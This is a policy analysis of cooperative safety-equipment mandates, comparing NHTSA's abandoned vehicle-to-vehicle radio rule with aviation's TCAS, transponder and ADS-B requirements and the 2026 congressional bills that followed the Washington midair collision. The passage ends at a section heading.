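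A rule for a few parties is cheaper and easier to enforce than a rule for all of them, but adoption may stop before it reaches the rest. This happens in the example if party 3 needs to see five other adopters before it joins. Party 10 adopts and parties 1 and 2 follow, but party 4 then sees three adopters when it needs four, so adoption stops at three out of ten. Schelling described a similar case in which adoption spreads unaided once it reaches 20 percent of a population but stops at 40 percent, even though the total benefit would be greatest if everyone adopted. To rely on a tipping set, a regulator needs to know roughly how much adoption each group of buyers is waiting for, and people are poor at estimating this for a device they have never used.

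In Heal and Kunreuther's real cases, adoption spread in different ways. Germany adopted unleaded petrol before Italy did, and so many German tourists drove to Italy that filling stations in parts of the country sold unleaded before the law required it. Airbags spread because Mercedes-Benz began fitting them at very high cost and mass production then made them cheaper for every carmaker. An airbag is an own-benefit measure, so other people's airbags helped a buyer only by lowering the price. Falling prices would help V2V too. If the $300 device came to cost $150, its critical mass would drop from 50 percent to 25 percent.

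When identical drivers meet at random, no small group of adopters can tip the rest into adopting. Half of the fleet in NHTSA's forecast is 121 million vehicles, about seven and a half years of new-car sales. A mandate on a subset is more likely to tip the rest where the same parties keep meeting, as in a port or around a busy airport. It has almost no chance of doing so with a weakest-link measure. Heal and Kunreuther's general result assumes that every additional adopter makes adoption more attractive to the rest. In the warehouse with twenty doors, however, the nineteenth firm has no reason to buy a lock after eighteen others have, unless it expects the twentieth to buy one too.

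Some safety measures work well without universal adoption. A tow cable is useful if either of two drivers has one, so Schelling expected the share of drivers carrying cables to settle below 100 percent. More cables than that would help a little, but requiring one in every car would waste money. Before requiring everyone to adopt a device, a regulator should check that the last 20 percent of adopters add some benefit. With vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, those last adopters add a great deal of benefit.

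### NHTSA's case for compulsion

NHTSA argued in 2014 that no carmaker would want to go first. In its 2017 proposal, it called the situation a "classic 'collective action' problem" and added that buyers would hesitate too. The agency also pointed to the slow spread of driver-assistance systems based on cameras and radar. Those systems help their owners from the first day, so it expected a system that depends on other cars to spread even more slowly.

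Carmakers mostly agreed. In their comments on the 2014 notice, they asked the federal government to take a large role, including by requiring the devices in new cars, much as the hockey player would have accepted a helmet rule. Hopper (2017), in *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication*, wrote for the industry association ITS America that a mandate would solve the "Chicken and Egg" problem. Industry support is weaker evidence than it looks, since some of these companies would have sold the equipment and all of them could pass on the cost. Still, it is hard to explain why carmakers would ask for a mandate if they expected the devices to spread without one.

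The main alternative was what NHTSA called an "if-equipped" standard. A carmaker could leave the radio out, but any radio it installed would have to meet the federal specification. This would have dealt with the compatibility trouble in Ann Arbor, so every radio sold would count toward critical mass.

NHTSA rejected an if-equipped standard as its main proposal for two reasons. Carmakers usually put new technology in their expensive models first, so the radios would spread too slowly for anyone to develop good warning software. With few radios on the road, industry would also have little reason to build the security system that lets a car check whether a message is genuine. Buyers would then worry more about hacking and tracking, and carmakers might drop the radios altogether. An if-equipped standard makes the radios compatible, but the first buyers still get little benefit until other cars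 have them. NHTSA did keep asking the public for evidence in favor of the option, including examples of networks that had grown without a mandate.

In 2014 General Motors announced that the 2017 Cadillac CTS, a luxury sedan, would have V2V. Brock and Scherber (2014), in *Public Interest Comment*, written for the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, cited the plan, along with work at BMW and Mercedes-Benz, as a sign that carmakers would develop the technology with or without a mandate. The CTS was a small test of that prediction. Cadillac fitted the radio to the car in 2017 and stopped making the car in 2019.

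Even if 50,000 of these cars had reached the road, an owner would have met another one only about once in 4,800 encounters, so a device worth $600 at full adoption would have been worth about 12 cents. General Motors presumably had other reasons for going first, such as a reputation for new technology, but the rest of the industry did not follow. The episode fits NHTSA's prediction about expensive models. It does not prove that the market would have failed, because a federal rule was pending throughout and other carmakers had good reason to wait for the final specification.

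### The case against compulsion

Brock and Scherber accepted that V2V becomes more useful as more people have it, but denied that this alone justifies a mandate. Fax machines have the same property, yet they spread in the 1980s without government help because businesses that sent each other a lot of documents bought them first. Sony and Philips agreed on a single design for the compact disc and arranged with CBS Records and other producers to have music ready when the first players went on sale. AT&T's Picturephone, an early video telephone, failed in the 1970s partly because few people had one, but it was also expensive for what it did, and forcing people to buy it would have wasted their money.

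The fax example doesn't transfer well to cars. Ten firms can form a useful fax network among themselves because each chooses whom it sends faxes to, but drivers can't choose which cars they might collide with. The compact disc is a better comparison, since a handful of carmakers could agree to install V2V together. The government had just helped arrange a similar agreement, announced by NHTSA in 2016, in which manufacturers would voluntarily make automatic emergency braking standard. But emergency braking protects the people who buy it, so a company that broke that agreement would be selling a visibly worse car. A company that left out V2V in the first few years would save the price of the radio on every car, and its customers would hardly notice. A voluntary V2V agreement would therefore have been hardest to keep in those years, when V2V needed it.

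The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, campaigned against the rule from 2014. Its *V2V Mandate Nixed* cites an estimate by the American Action Forum, another think tank, that the rule would cost $108 billion in the long term, more than all but one regulation of the previous decade. That equals only about two years of benefits at the level NHTSA projected for 2051, so the argument depends on whether those benefits would ever arrive. The distribution of the cost is a harder problem. Brock and Scherber noted that the radio would take up a larger share of the price of a cheap car, and that early buyers might replace their cars before seeing any benefit. NHTSA itself estimated that the first cars to repay their cost over their lifetimes would be those of model years 2024 to 2026, so buyers in the first three to five years would lose money as a group.

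**Privacy.** A car with V2V broadcasts its position ten times a second. Brock and Scherber doubted that NHTSA could ever persuade people that the police and others would not listen in. NHTSA replied that the messages would carry no name, license plate or vehicle identification number. Each car would also use 20 digital certificates a week, switching between them every five minutes, so that nobody could use a certificate to follow a car for long. Anyone could already track a driver more cheaply with license-plate cameras or toll records. But the agency also conceded that V2V created new privacy risks that it could not fully remove, and that it had no power over private companies that collected the broadcasts. Its reply is good on how hard tracking would be, but weak on what the law would do about it.

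Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radios would need software updates and new certificates, and NHTSA had no authority to make owners install them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments to NHTSA on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications* cited a finding that nearly one in ten cars had its check-engine light on, and predicted that owners would ignore a V2V warning light too. Both cars in a pair need a working radio to communicate, so if a tenth of radios lapsed, only 81 percent of pairs could do so even with V2V in every car.

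Cameras and radar compete with V2V, improve every year, and work even if no other car has them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute added that even the carmakers most in favor of the mandate were building prototype self-driving cars without V2V. NHTSA answered that radios and sensors complement each other, but that doesn't settle how many intersection and left-turn crashes will be left in twenty years. Brock and Scherber objected that the agency had measured V2V against today's crashes instead of the crashes that future cars would still have. The 2016 impact analysis partly addressed this with two scenarios for automated cars.

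The strongest objection to the rule NHTSA proposed is that a regulator may choose the wrong technology. In 1950 the Federal Communications Commission made a color television system developed by CBS the official US standard. Existing sets could not display its broadcasts, and the commission reversed itself in 1953. Brock and Scherber used this and other cases to argue that regulators cannot predict which technology will win, however much analysis they do. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thought that 5G mobile networks could do the same job at less public expense, without the nearly 20,000 roadside units that one version of NHTSA's plan required. The agency answered that carmakers could use another technology as long as it could communicate with the original radios. That keeps the fleet compatible, but any new technology then has to support the old system for as long as the old cars last.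 The critics had the stronger argument, as NHTSA withdrew the rule in 2023 after a newer protocol had appeared.

The critics and the agency both relied on the squared penetration rate from the last section. The critics concluded that a mandate would bring almost no benefit for decades, while the agency concluded that nobody would buy the radios without one. Both conclusions follow, so choosing between the two positions requires judging whether the benefit at full adoption will still exist once the whole fleet has the radios.

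### Insurance, ratings and procurement

A regulator who doubts that judgment can try something less drastic than a mandate. Each alternative changes a different part of the critical-mass test.

A subsidy lowers the cost to buyers. Heal and Kunreuther suggest that paying early adopters can be enough if they form a tipping set. For the $300 device, the payment needed to persuade the next buyer falls from $300 at zero penetration to nothing at 50 percent. The average is $150, or about $18 billion over 121 million cars. The total would be smaller if buyers looked ahead or differed from each other. A subsidy would be fairer than a mandate because taxpayers, not early buyers, would bear the loss, but it would be no cheaper.

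Insurance discounts work well for own-benefit measures because an insurer saves on claims from the first customer who adopts. With a cooperative measure, the insurer has the same problem as the buyer, because the benefit depends on how many others have adopted. At 40 percent penetration, the next buyer's own benefit falls $60 short of the price, and the purchase is worth $240 to other owners. An insurer that covered a quarter of those owners, and bore the full cost of their crashes, could pay the $60 out of its savings. At 10 percent penetration, the buyer is $240 short and the other owners together gain only $60, so no insurer could fund the discount without losing money for years. Discounts might therefore speed up adoption already under way, and they are more likely to work where one insurer covers a large share of the parties.

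Safety ratings help when buyers underestimate how much a feature would benefit them. NHTSA announced in 2015 that it would add automatic emergency braking to the recommended features in its five-star ratings, a year before the manufacturers' agreement. To rate an early V2V car honestly, the agency would have to tell buyers that the radio was nearly useless for now. It could award stars for protecting other people, but buyers would then no longer know what the stars meant.

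Procurement is the most promising substitute for a mandate when a government owns many of the vehicles that meet each other. A city that puts radios in its buses, police cars and garbage trucks creates a cluster of equipped vehicles at once, as New York did for its pilot. But a large buyer cannot make a poor standard succeed. Brock and Scherber describe how, from August 1990, the US government required federal agencies to buy networking products that followed its official protocol, called GOSIP. Such products were slow to appear, and agencies found the rule hard to follow. Most agencies chose internet protocols once the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Private buyers had been free to use internet protocols throughout, so the government's bad guess did them little harm.

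## Choosing which equipment to require: transponders, TCAS and ADS-B in aircraft

A regulator who imposes a safety mandate must also decide what equipment to require of each party, and the requirements can differ. Since the late 1980s, US aviation law has required airlines to carry TCAS, an expensive device that detects other aircraft, and nearly all other aircraft near busy airports to carry transponders, which are cheap and make them detectable. This arrangement did not prevent a collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people, and Congress has spent much of 2026 arguing about which equipment was missing.

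### How TCAS works

The transponder is a cheap radio that replies automatically to radio queries. To identify aircraft on radar, air traffic control sends a query from a ground antenna, and the transponder replies with a four-digit code. Most transponders also report altitude, using the aircraft's pressure instruments. The newest common type, Mode S, gives each aircraft a unique address and can exchange short data messages.

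The expensive device is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends the same kind of query from the air. The version on large airliners, TCAS II, repeats these steps about once a second:

1. It sends a query and times each reply. Radio waves take about 124 microseconds to reach an aircraft 10 nautical miles away and return, so the delay gives the range.
2. It reads the other aircraft's altitude from the reply. A directional antenna adds a rough bearing, which is good enough for a cockpit display but too coarse for advice to turn left or right.
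3. It compares successive replies to work out how fast the two aircraft are closing, and divides range by closing speed to estimate the time left before they meet.
4. If that time falls below a threshold and the altitudes are also converging, it issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft.
5. If the time falls below a shorter threshold, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, to descend or to limit a climb or descent already under way.

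Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when the calculated time to closest approach falls to 48 seconds, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would be about 12.8 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory and about 9.3 at the resolution advisory. TCAS also applies a minimum distance, because two aircraft converging slowly could get dangerously close while the calculated time was still long.

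The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, where aircraft routinely pass near each other. Just above 1,000 feet, they are 25 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 for a resolution advisory. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS II issues traffic advisories, at about 20 seconds, but no resolution advisories, because an aircraft there has little room to descend and is often close to other traffic on purpose.

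TCAS II projects a climb and a descent against the other aircraft's path, assuming that the pilot takes about five seconds to react, and picks the one that gives more vertical separation. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate through their Mode S transponders. The unit that chooses first sends its choice to the other, which must then choose the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the unit with the higher Mode S address reverses.

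### A cheap part for everyone and an expensive part for airlines

TCAS II does not need a matching unit in the other aircraft. What it can do depends on what the other aircraft carries.

| Equipment in the other aircraft | Protection for an airliner with TCAS II |
|---|---|
| No transponder | None |
| Transponder without altitude | Traffic advisory only |
| Altitude-reporting transponder | Traffic and resolution advisories |
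| TCAS II | Coordinated resolution advisories |

The first airline to install TCAS II was immediately protected against every aircraft with an altitude-reporting transponder. If 90 percent of the aircraft its planes met had such a transponder, TCAS II covered 90 percent of those encounters. Transponders, unlike V2V radios, were already useful to the pilots who carried them because air traffic controllers relied on them.

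The two accidents behind the US mandates show why it mattered which aircraft carried which equipment. In September 1978 a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 hit a small Cessna over San Diego, killing 144 people. The airliner's crew had told controllers that they could see traffic ahead, then lost sight of it. In August 1986 an Aeroméxico DC-9 hit a small Piper that had strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82. The Piper's transponder did not report altitude, so TCAS II could have issued a traffic advisory but no instruction to climb or descend. Because both collisions involved a light aircraft, a rule for airliners alone would have helped only if the light aircraft had a transponder that could reply.

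Congress passed a law in December 1987 that required TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 seats. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, followed in 1988 with a rule on altitude-reporting transponders. The duties arrived in this order:

| In force from | Equipment | Who must carry it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | Altitude-reporting transponder | Nearly all aircraft within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports or above 10,000 feet |
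| End of 1993 (originally 1991) | TCAS II | Airliners with more than 30 seats |
| End of 1995 | TCAS I, which gives traffic advisories only | Airliners with 10 to 30 seats |
| January 2005 | TCAS II | Large cargo aircraft |
| January 2020 | ADS-B Out, described below | Nearly all aircraft in busy airspace |

The order of the deadlines was sensible because most of the cheap transponders were in place before airlines had to finish buying the expensive TCAS units, so each new unit had transponders to detect. The division of cost is also defensible, since an airliner can spread the price of TCAS over thousands of passengers and a two-seat Cessna can't. The Cessna's occupants also benefit when the airliner climbs out of their way.

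The transponder rule applies to certain airspace, regardless of who owns the aircraft. A farmer who flies a small plane far from any large airport can do without a transponder, but must fit one before flying into the ring around Los Angeles. This is the deliberate clustering described earlier, and it makes enforcement easier because controllers can keep aircraft without transponders out of the airspace. Gliders, balloons and some old aircraft without engine-driven electrical systems get exceptions, so coverage in the ring is high but incomplete.

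The omission of cargo aircraft is harder to defend. The 1987 law based the TCAS requirement on the number of passenger seats, so for more than a decade a freighter the size of an airliner could fly without TCAS, although colliding with it was as dangerous as colliding with an airliner.

### Überlingen: two working units and one disobeyed instruction

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757, both with working TCAS II units, approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller at the screens in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

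The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who could not see what TCAS had advised and repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft were descending when they collided about 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

In this case, TCAS made things worse than having no equipment. If neither aircraft had carried it, the Boeing would have stayed level and the controller's instruction would probably have taken the Tupolev underneath it. TCAS coordination moves both aircraft, so it depends on both crews obeying as well as both units working. If each crew obeys 95 percent of the time, both obey in about 90 percent of encounters. Most of the rest would end safely, because one obedient crew is usually enough when the other flies straight on. The danger comes when one crew moves in the direction the other crew's unit has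 chosen.

German accident investigators found in 2004 that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS advisory, but they also blamed international, national and airline instructions on TCAS. These were incomplete and partly contradictory, so a crew could believe that a controller's instructions took priority over the system's. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, had already changed its procedures in November 2003 to make clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. Engineers later improved the software so that TCAS reverses an advisory more reliably when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

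A regulator who counted only installed units would have classed this encounter as fully covered. For a cooperative measure, adoption has to mean the share of parties who have the equipment, keep it working and act on it. A mandate therefore has to include training and a rule about whose instructions take priority.

### ADS-B: requiring the sender and leaving the receiver optional

With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its position from satellites and broadcasts it about once a second, along with its altitude, speed and direction, without being queried. ADS-B Out sends these broadcasts, and ADS-B In receives them and shows pilots nearby traffic. ADS-B In can predict paths better and warn earlier than TCAS because it uses precise positions, while TCAS has only range and a rough bearing.

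In May 2010 the FAA issued a rule requiring ADS-B Out from 1 January 2020 in roughly the airspace where it already required transponders. That airspace included the areas around the busiest airports, most airspace above 10,000 feet, and all airspace from 18,000 feet up. The rule left ADS-B In optional because the FAA judged that its cockpit uses were not ready for a mandate.

Requiring only that vehicles send signals would have been absurd for cars, but it made sense for aircraft because the FAA itself was the first receiver. The agency wanted ADS-B mainly to give controllers better positions than radar could, and it built a national network of ground stations to pick up the signals, so even the first aircraft to broadcast had a receiver.

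Owners of small aircraft still gained little from being seen, and they had to pay for it. In September 2016 the FAA began offering a $500 rebate to owners of single-engine piston aircraft, with up to 20,000 available. About half were unclaimed after a year, and the agency reopened the offer in October 2018. The rebate covered only part of the cost, and owners could wait without loss because the deadline was more than three years away.

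The 2010 rule also created a compatibility problem. Aircraft that stay below 18,000 feet may broadcast on a different frequency from airliners, and a receiver tuned to one frequency cannot pick up the other. Ground stations therefore rebroadcast each group's positions on the other's frequency. They also send out radar positions for aircraft that have a transponder but no ADS-B. Near the ground at a small airport, out of a station's reach, two aircraft on different frequencies may not receive each other's positions.

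There was a respectable argument for leaving the receiver, ADS-B In, optional. Once nearly every aircraft sends, a receiver protects its buyer from the first day, so its critical mass is close to zero. (In the earlier example, universal senders raised coverage from 9 to 51 percent.) ADS-B In was therefore much closer to a seat belt than to a V2V radio, and owners who wanted it could buy it. But airlines might not buy it, since passengers have no say and an airline that already has TCAS may see little reason to spend more.

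### The Washington collision

At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates US transport accidents, put most of the blame on the airspace. Its findings appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or ALERT Act. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on warnings about collisions. Controllers also relied too much on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, as the San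 Diego crew did in 1978. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included the limits of both aircraft's alerting systems and the FAA's failure to act on the NTSB's advice about ADS-B In.

TCAS on the jet worked as designed. It gave the crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, close to the 20-second threshold for aircraft near the ground (Senate Commerce Committee, *Families, Safety Advocates, Air Traffic Controllers, Pilots, Flight Attendants, Airports, Regional Airlines*). It did not instruct them to climb because its altitude limits blocked that instruction (UA.News, *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, 2026). The NTSB estimated that ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, and the helicopter's crew at 48 seconds.

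The extra 40 seconds matter a great deal to a crew on final approach at night. Instead of having 19 seconds to find a helicopter's lights against a city while flying the landing, they have 59, which gives them time to ask the tower or abandon the approach. The NTSB's figure measures only warning time, and someone still has to react. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, made the stronger claim in testimony that the crash would not have happened with ADS-B In aboard.

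The Black Hawk was also not transmitting ADS-B Out. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that a 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon let some military aircraft fly without it, and that Congress wrote the exemption into law in the defense act for fiscal 2019. The military's reason was that ADS-B signals are mostly unencrypted and tracking websites publish them. The Army's own investigation, which became public in October 2026, found that the Black Hawk's crew had permission to fly without transmitting and that its equipment had also partly failed. The Army then inspected all 3,585 of its helicopters to check that their settings would let ADS-B Out work properly. Ending the exemption would not have been enough for this flight, because the crew could have switched on ADS-B Out and still not transmitted properly.

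Warning the jet's crew earlier would have required both a receiver in the jet and a good position for the helicopter. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its pilots would have received nothing from a helicopter broadcast. Some accounts therefore put too much weight on the sender, such as Representative Jay Obernolte's statement to the House that the accident would not have happened if the helicopter had been broadcasting (Congressional Record, 2026). In the same record, Representative Rick Larsen pointed out that the NTSB did not include some of its early theories about ADS-B Out in the probable cause.

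According to House members in the Congressional Record, the NTSB had been calling for ADS-B In since 2008 and had made 17 or 18 recommendations by early 2026. Homendy told senators that the recommendations had been "rejected, sidelined or just plain ignored". American Airlines had been voluntarily fitting ADS-B In to its own aircraft, but the regional jet flying under its name had none. If the receiver mostly benefits the aircraft carrying it, it spread as such measures often do without a mandate, with some operators adopting it early and others not at all.

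### The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act

In December 2025 the U.S. Senate unanimously passed the *Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform Act*, or ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In wherever the law already requires ADS-B Out. The House voted on it in February 2026 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 264 to 133, one vote short of passage (DLA Piper, *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act*, 2026). The Pentagon had endorsed the bill in December but withdrew its support just before the House vote, citing costs and security.

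Leaders of two House committees had by then introduced the ALERT Act as their alternative. The first version left the choice of equipment to the FAA, and Homendy called it "watered down". The House rewrote it to require ADS-B In and passed it by 396 to 10 on 14 April 2026. The NTSB then said the bill addressed the shortcomings it had found.

| | ROTOR Act | ALERT Act, as the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
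| Scope | Aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, except drones | Non-military aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, with a built-in combined system for those that must already carry TCAS |
| Deadline | 31 December 2031, plus up to one year on request | 31 December 2031, plus up to two years for the combined system |
| Portable receivers | For private flights in aircraft under 12,500 pounds, and some military aircraft | For aircraft outside the TCAS group, if the FAA finds them equally safe |
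| Military aircraft | Narrows the exception for silent flights | Deals with them in a separate part on the Defense Department |
| Other measures | Safety reviews at airports and data sharing with the military | Responds to all 50 NTSB recommendations, including routes and controller training |

The ALERT Act specifies more carefully how TCAS and ADS-B should work together. Airliners would get a successor to TCAS II, known as ACAS Xa, that uses ADS-B and also keeps querying transponders. The position an aircraft broadcasts over ADS-B depends on its satellite signal, which an attacker can jam or fake, whereas TCAS measures range itself. Civil helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports would eventually need their own version. The FAA would also have to study whether TCAS-type advisories could safely continue at lower altitudes, which is directly relevant because the jet received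 no instruction to climb.

Obernolte argued that TCAS II was already superior to ADS-B In, and that ADS-B would not work near the ground at most of the small airports in his district because it depended on air traffic control signals. He was partly right, because aircraft on different frequencies need a ground station to rebroadcast their signals to each other, but aircraft on the same frequency receive each other directly. His case for TCAS II is weakest near the ground, where the system issues no resolution advisories.

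**Portable receivers.** A portable unit that displays traffic on a tablet costs about $400, according to Representative Robert Onder, who supported the ROTOR Act. Allowing these units in small aircraft would increase adoption quickly and cheaply. Labor groups objected that pilots must look away from their instruments to use them, and the NTSB found them inadequate for that reason in simulations. Both the ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act would keep portable units out of airliners, so the jet in the Washington collision would have needed a built-in system under either bill. For small private aircraft, the alternative to a portable receiver is often no receiver, so allowing portable units there seems the better rule, provided they sound an audible alert, as the ALERT Act would require.

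Onder put American's cost at about $50,000 and one or two days out of service per aircraft. At that price, equipping 5,500 airliners would cost about $275 million, though aircraft with older cockpits could cost much more to equip. Representative Sam Graves, who chairs the House Transportation Committee, warned against repeating the mistake of the 2012 ADS-B In mandate, which Congress repealed in 2018 because the technology was not mature enough for many operators. Graves quoted an NTSB board member who still considered it an emerging technology with barriers to wide use, and Graves feared an "operational crisis in 2031".

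The ROTOR Act would instruct the FAA to presume that ADS-B In is worth its cost unless clear and compelling evidence shows otherwise. That would make a rule harder to stall, but it would also settle by statute a calculation that the agency ought to do. The ROTOR Act also has a firmer timetable than the ALERT Act. It would require a final rule within two years, so if it passed in December 2026, airlines would have about three years to install the equipment. The ALERT Act would give the FAA up to 32 months to propose its airliner rule and another year to finish it. If that act passed in the same month, the final rule could come as late as August 2030, only 16 months before the deadline, and the FAA could then extend the deadline by two years. The victims' families welcomed the House's changes but withheld their endorsement until it set firmer dates.

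Some small-aircraft owners dislike ADS-B Out because airports and others can use the broadcasts to bill them. The ALERT Act would forbid anyone to use ADS-B data to identify an aircraft in order to collect money from its owner without consent. NHTSA lacked the power to offer drivers similar protection from companies that collected V2V broadcasts.

**Military aircraft.** Most of the dispute was over who could fly without transmitting. The 2018 exemption was for "sensitive government missions", and the ROTOR Act would exclude routine, unclassified and proficiency flights from that category. Agencies would have to tell air traffic control when an aircraft was not transmitting, and the FAA would have to notify Congress of any agency that used the exception five or more times in a month. The bill would also repeal a provision in the fiscal 2026 defense act that widened the exemption near Washington.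 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Who Thinks It's a Good Idea* that the provision allowed the military to operate in the way that had led to the collision.

Representative Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, objected that the ROTOR Act would make fighters and bombers regularly broadcast their positions and would give the FAA the final say. The first objection is only partly right, because the bill would let classified missions fly without broadcasting. But a bomber on an ordinary training flight through busy airspace would have to broadcast, and an adversary could learn something from many such flights.

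The security argument applies to transmitting and hardly at all to receiving, because a receiver does not reveal the aircraft. Suppose 10 percent of the aircraft around an airport fly silently, without transmitting, and all the others both transmit and receive. If the silent aircraft have no receivers, nobody gets an ADS-B warning in any encounter involving one of them, which is 19 percent of encounters (1 − 0.9²). If they do have receivers, only encounters between two silent aircraft go without a warning, which is 1 percent (0.1²). When a silent aircraft meets a transmitting one, only the silent crew gets the warning and must do the avoiding. Still, requiring ADS-B In on military aircraft is much easier to justify than requiring ADS-B Out.

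The Army's investigators recommended something similar, with off-the-shelf receivers on all flights in heavy urban areas and ADS-B Out around the busiest airports. Larsen claimed that the ROTOR Act's receiver requirement would not apply to military aircraft, since the FAA's equipment rules do not apply to them. The text is less clear, because it lets the FAA accept alternative receivers for "qualifying military aircraft", which would be unnecessary if the requirement applied to none of them.

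### Where the legislation stands

On 17 November 2026, Cantwell and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, announced an agreement in principle between the two chambers. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that airliners and other civilian aircraft would have to carry ADS-B In. The requirement would apply in airspace where ADS-B Out is already mandatory, so a balloon or vintage aircraft allowed to fly without ADS-B Out would not automatically need ADS-B In. The rules for military aircraft remained unsettled, according to both KSL and Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026).

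They were still open in early December. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that the Army put off plans to resume training flights near the airport that month, after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and now hopes to resume them in January. Cruz expects Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. If it doesn't, the new Congress will have to start over in January.

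## Setting the phase-in: train control and the failed vehicle-to-vehicle rule

Once a regulator has chosen the equipment for a cooperative measure, the schedule it sets determines how many early buyers pay for protection they do not yet get, and how long they wait for it. In 2017 NHTSA proposed a five-year schedule for V2V radios but abandoned it before any carmaker had to comply. In 2008 Congress ordered railroads to install equipment that stops a train when its crew fails to, and the railroads finished five years after the original deadline.

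### Choices in a phase-in

A rule can cover only new equipment or also require retrofits. Installing a part in the factory is cheaper than retrofitting it, and owners don't have to take their cars to a garage. But the fleet turns over so slowly that a vehicle-to-vehicle rule limited to new cars would take more than a decade to deliver half its benefit.

By NHTSA's figures, a retrofit would have paid off much sooner. Even if fitting an old car cost $600, about twice the top of the agency's $135 to $301 range for a new one, equipping all 242 million light vehicles would have cost about $145 billion. A nearly fully equipped fleet would have saved $53 billion to $71 billion a year, repaying that cost in two to three years. But NHTSA had no power to order a retrofit, garages would have struggled to handle the whole fleet, and the devices in the Ann Arbor test were expected to last only three to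 five years. The FAA could make owners of existing aircraft install ADS-B Out by January 2020 because it could keep aircraft without it out of busy airspace.

The regulator also has to choose a lead time, the gap between the final rule and the first day anyone must comply. Even when the first year's benefit is close to zero, a year's delay reduces the total benefit, because the program reaches every later level of benefit a year late. NHTSA's forecast implies net benefits of about $550 billion to $800 billion by 2060, discounted at 3 percent a year. Starting a year later would reduce that by about 3 percent, or $16 billion to $23 billion.

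Waiting can still be the better choice if the technology is unsettled. Suppose a regulator could either start now, at the risk that a change of radio standard in the third year makes every installed radio useless, or wait one year and be certain of the standard. A change in the third year would waste $9 billion to $11 billion of equipment and delay the benefits by three years, which would cost another $47 billion to $68 billion. Waiting is better if the chance of such a change is above roughly 30 percent.

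A single deadline for everyone suits a retrofit because, if all owners install the equipment in the final months, hardly anyone spends years carrying a device that has nothing to communicate with. But the owners then all need the same few installers at once, and if most of an industry misses the deadline, the regulator must either overlook the breach or shut the industry down. Requiring the equipment on a gradually rising percentage of vehicles spreads out the work and lets engineers find faults while few vehicles are affected, but it lengthens the period in which buyers pay for little protection.

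The early benefit also depends on the order in which parties must comply. A rule could start with a cluster, such as a city's buses and taxis, but NHTSA's percentages applied to new cars regardless of where their buyers drove.

A subsidy can compensate people who have to adopt first. Buyers in the first three years of the V2V rule would have lost money even under NHTSA's most favorable assumptions. Paying for their radios would have cost the government about $9 billion to $11 billion, a small amount compared with the forecast net benefits.

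Extensions help when a deadline proves impossible to meet, but they are unfair to parties who met it. With a cooperative measure, those parties also get less protection than they paid for, because their equipment has fewer others to work with. If an industry expects an extension, each company has a reason to start late.

### NHTSA's schedule for V2V

NHTSA proposed two years of lead time after a final rule, then a three-year phase-in. Half of new light vehicles would need radios in the first year, three quarters in the second and all in the third. The agency assumed it would issue the rule in 2019, so the phase-in would run from 2021 to 2023.

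Suppliers needed the two years to begin mass production, which a market study expected to take 18 months to two years. Carmakers needed them so they could add the radio during a minor update, which a model usually gets three or four years after a major redesign. NHTSA called the phase-in steps "aggressive" and justified them by the need to have the radio in a large share of vehicles.

The agency left the warning software voluntary. It estimated that also requiring two warnings would add less than 0.1 percent to the cost of the technology and let the program break even about two years sooner. It decided against this because it had no reliable tests for the software and feared that false warnings would teach drivers to ignore the system. The worry was reasonable, but leaving the software voluntary meant that the first cars would have radios and almost no warnings.

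NHTSA also decided not to give carmakers credit for complying early, because it thought they already had enough reason to consider it, such as the chance to get to market before their competitors. That is hard to reconcile with its main argument for the mandate, that no carmaker would want to go first.

The agency's estimates for an "if-equipped" rule, which would have let carmakers leave the radio out, show how poorly V2V works with partial adoption. The agency assumed that voluntary adoption would climb by five percentage points a year and stop at 25 percent of new cars. The average annual cost would be about 26 percent of the mandate's, but the benefit would reach at most 6 percent of the mandate's, because benefits grow with the square of the equipped share and 0.25² is about 6 percent. The program would not break even until sometime between 2037 and 2055.

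### Why NHTSA gave two payback dates

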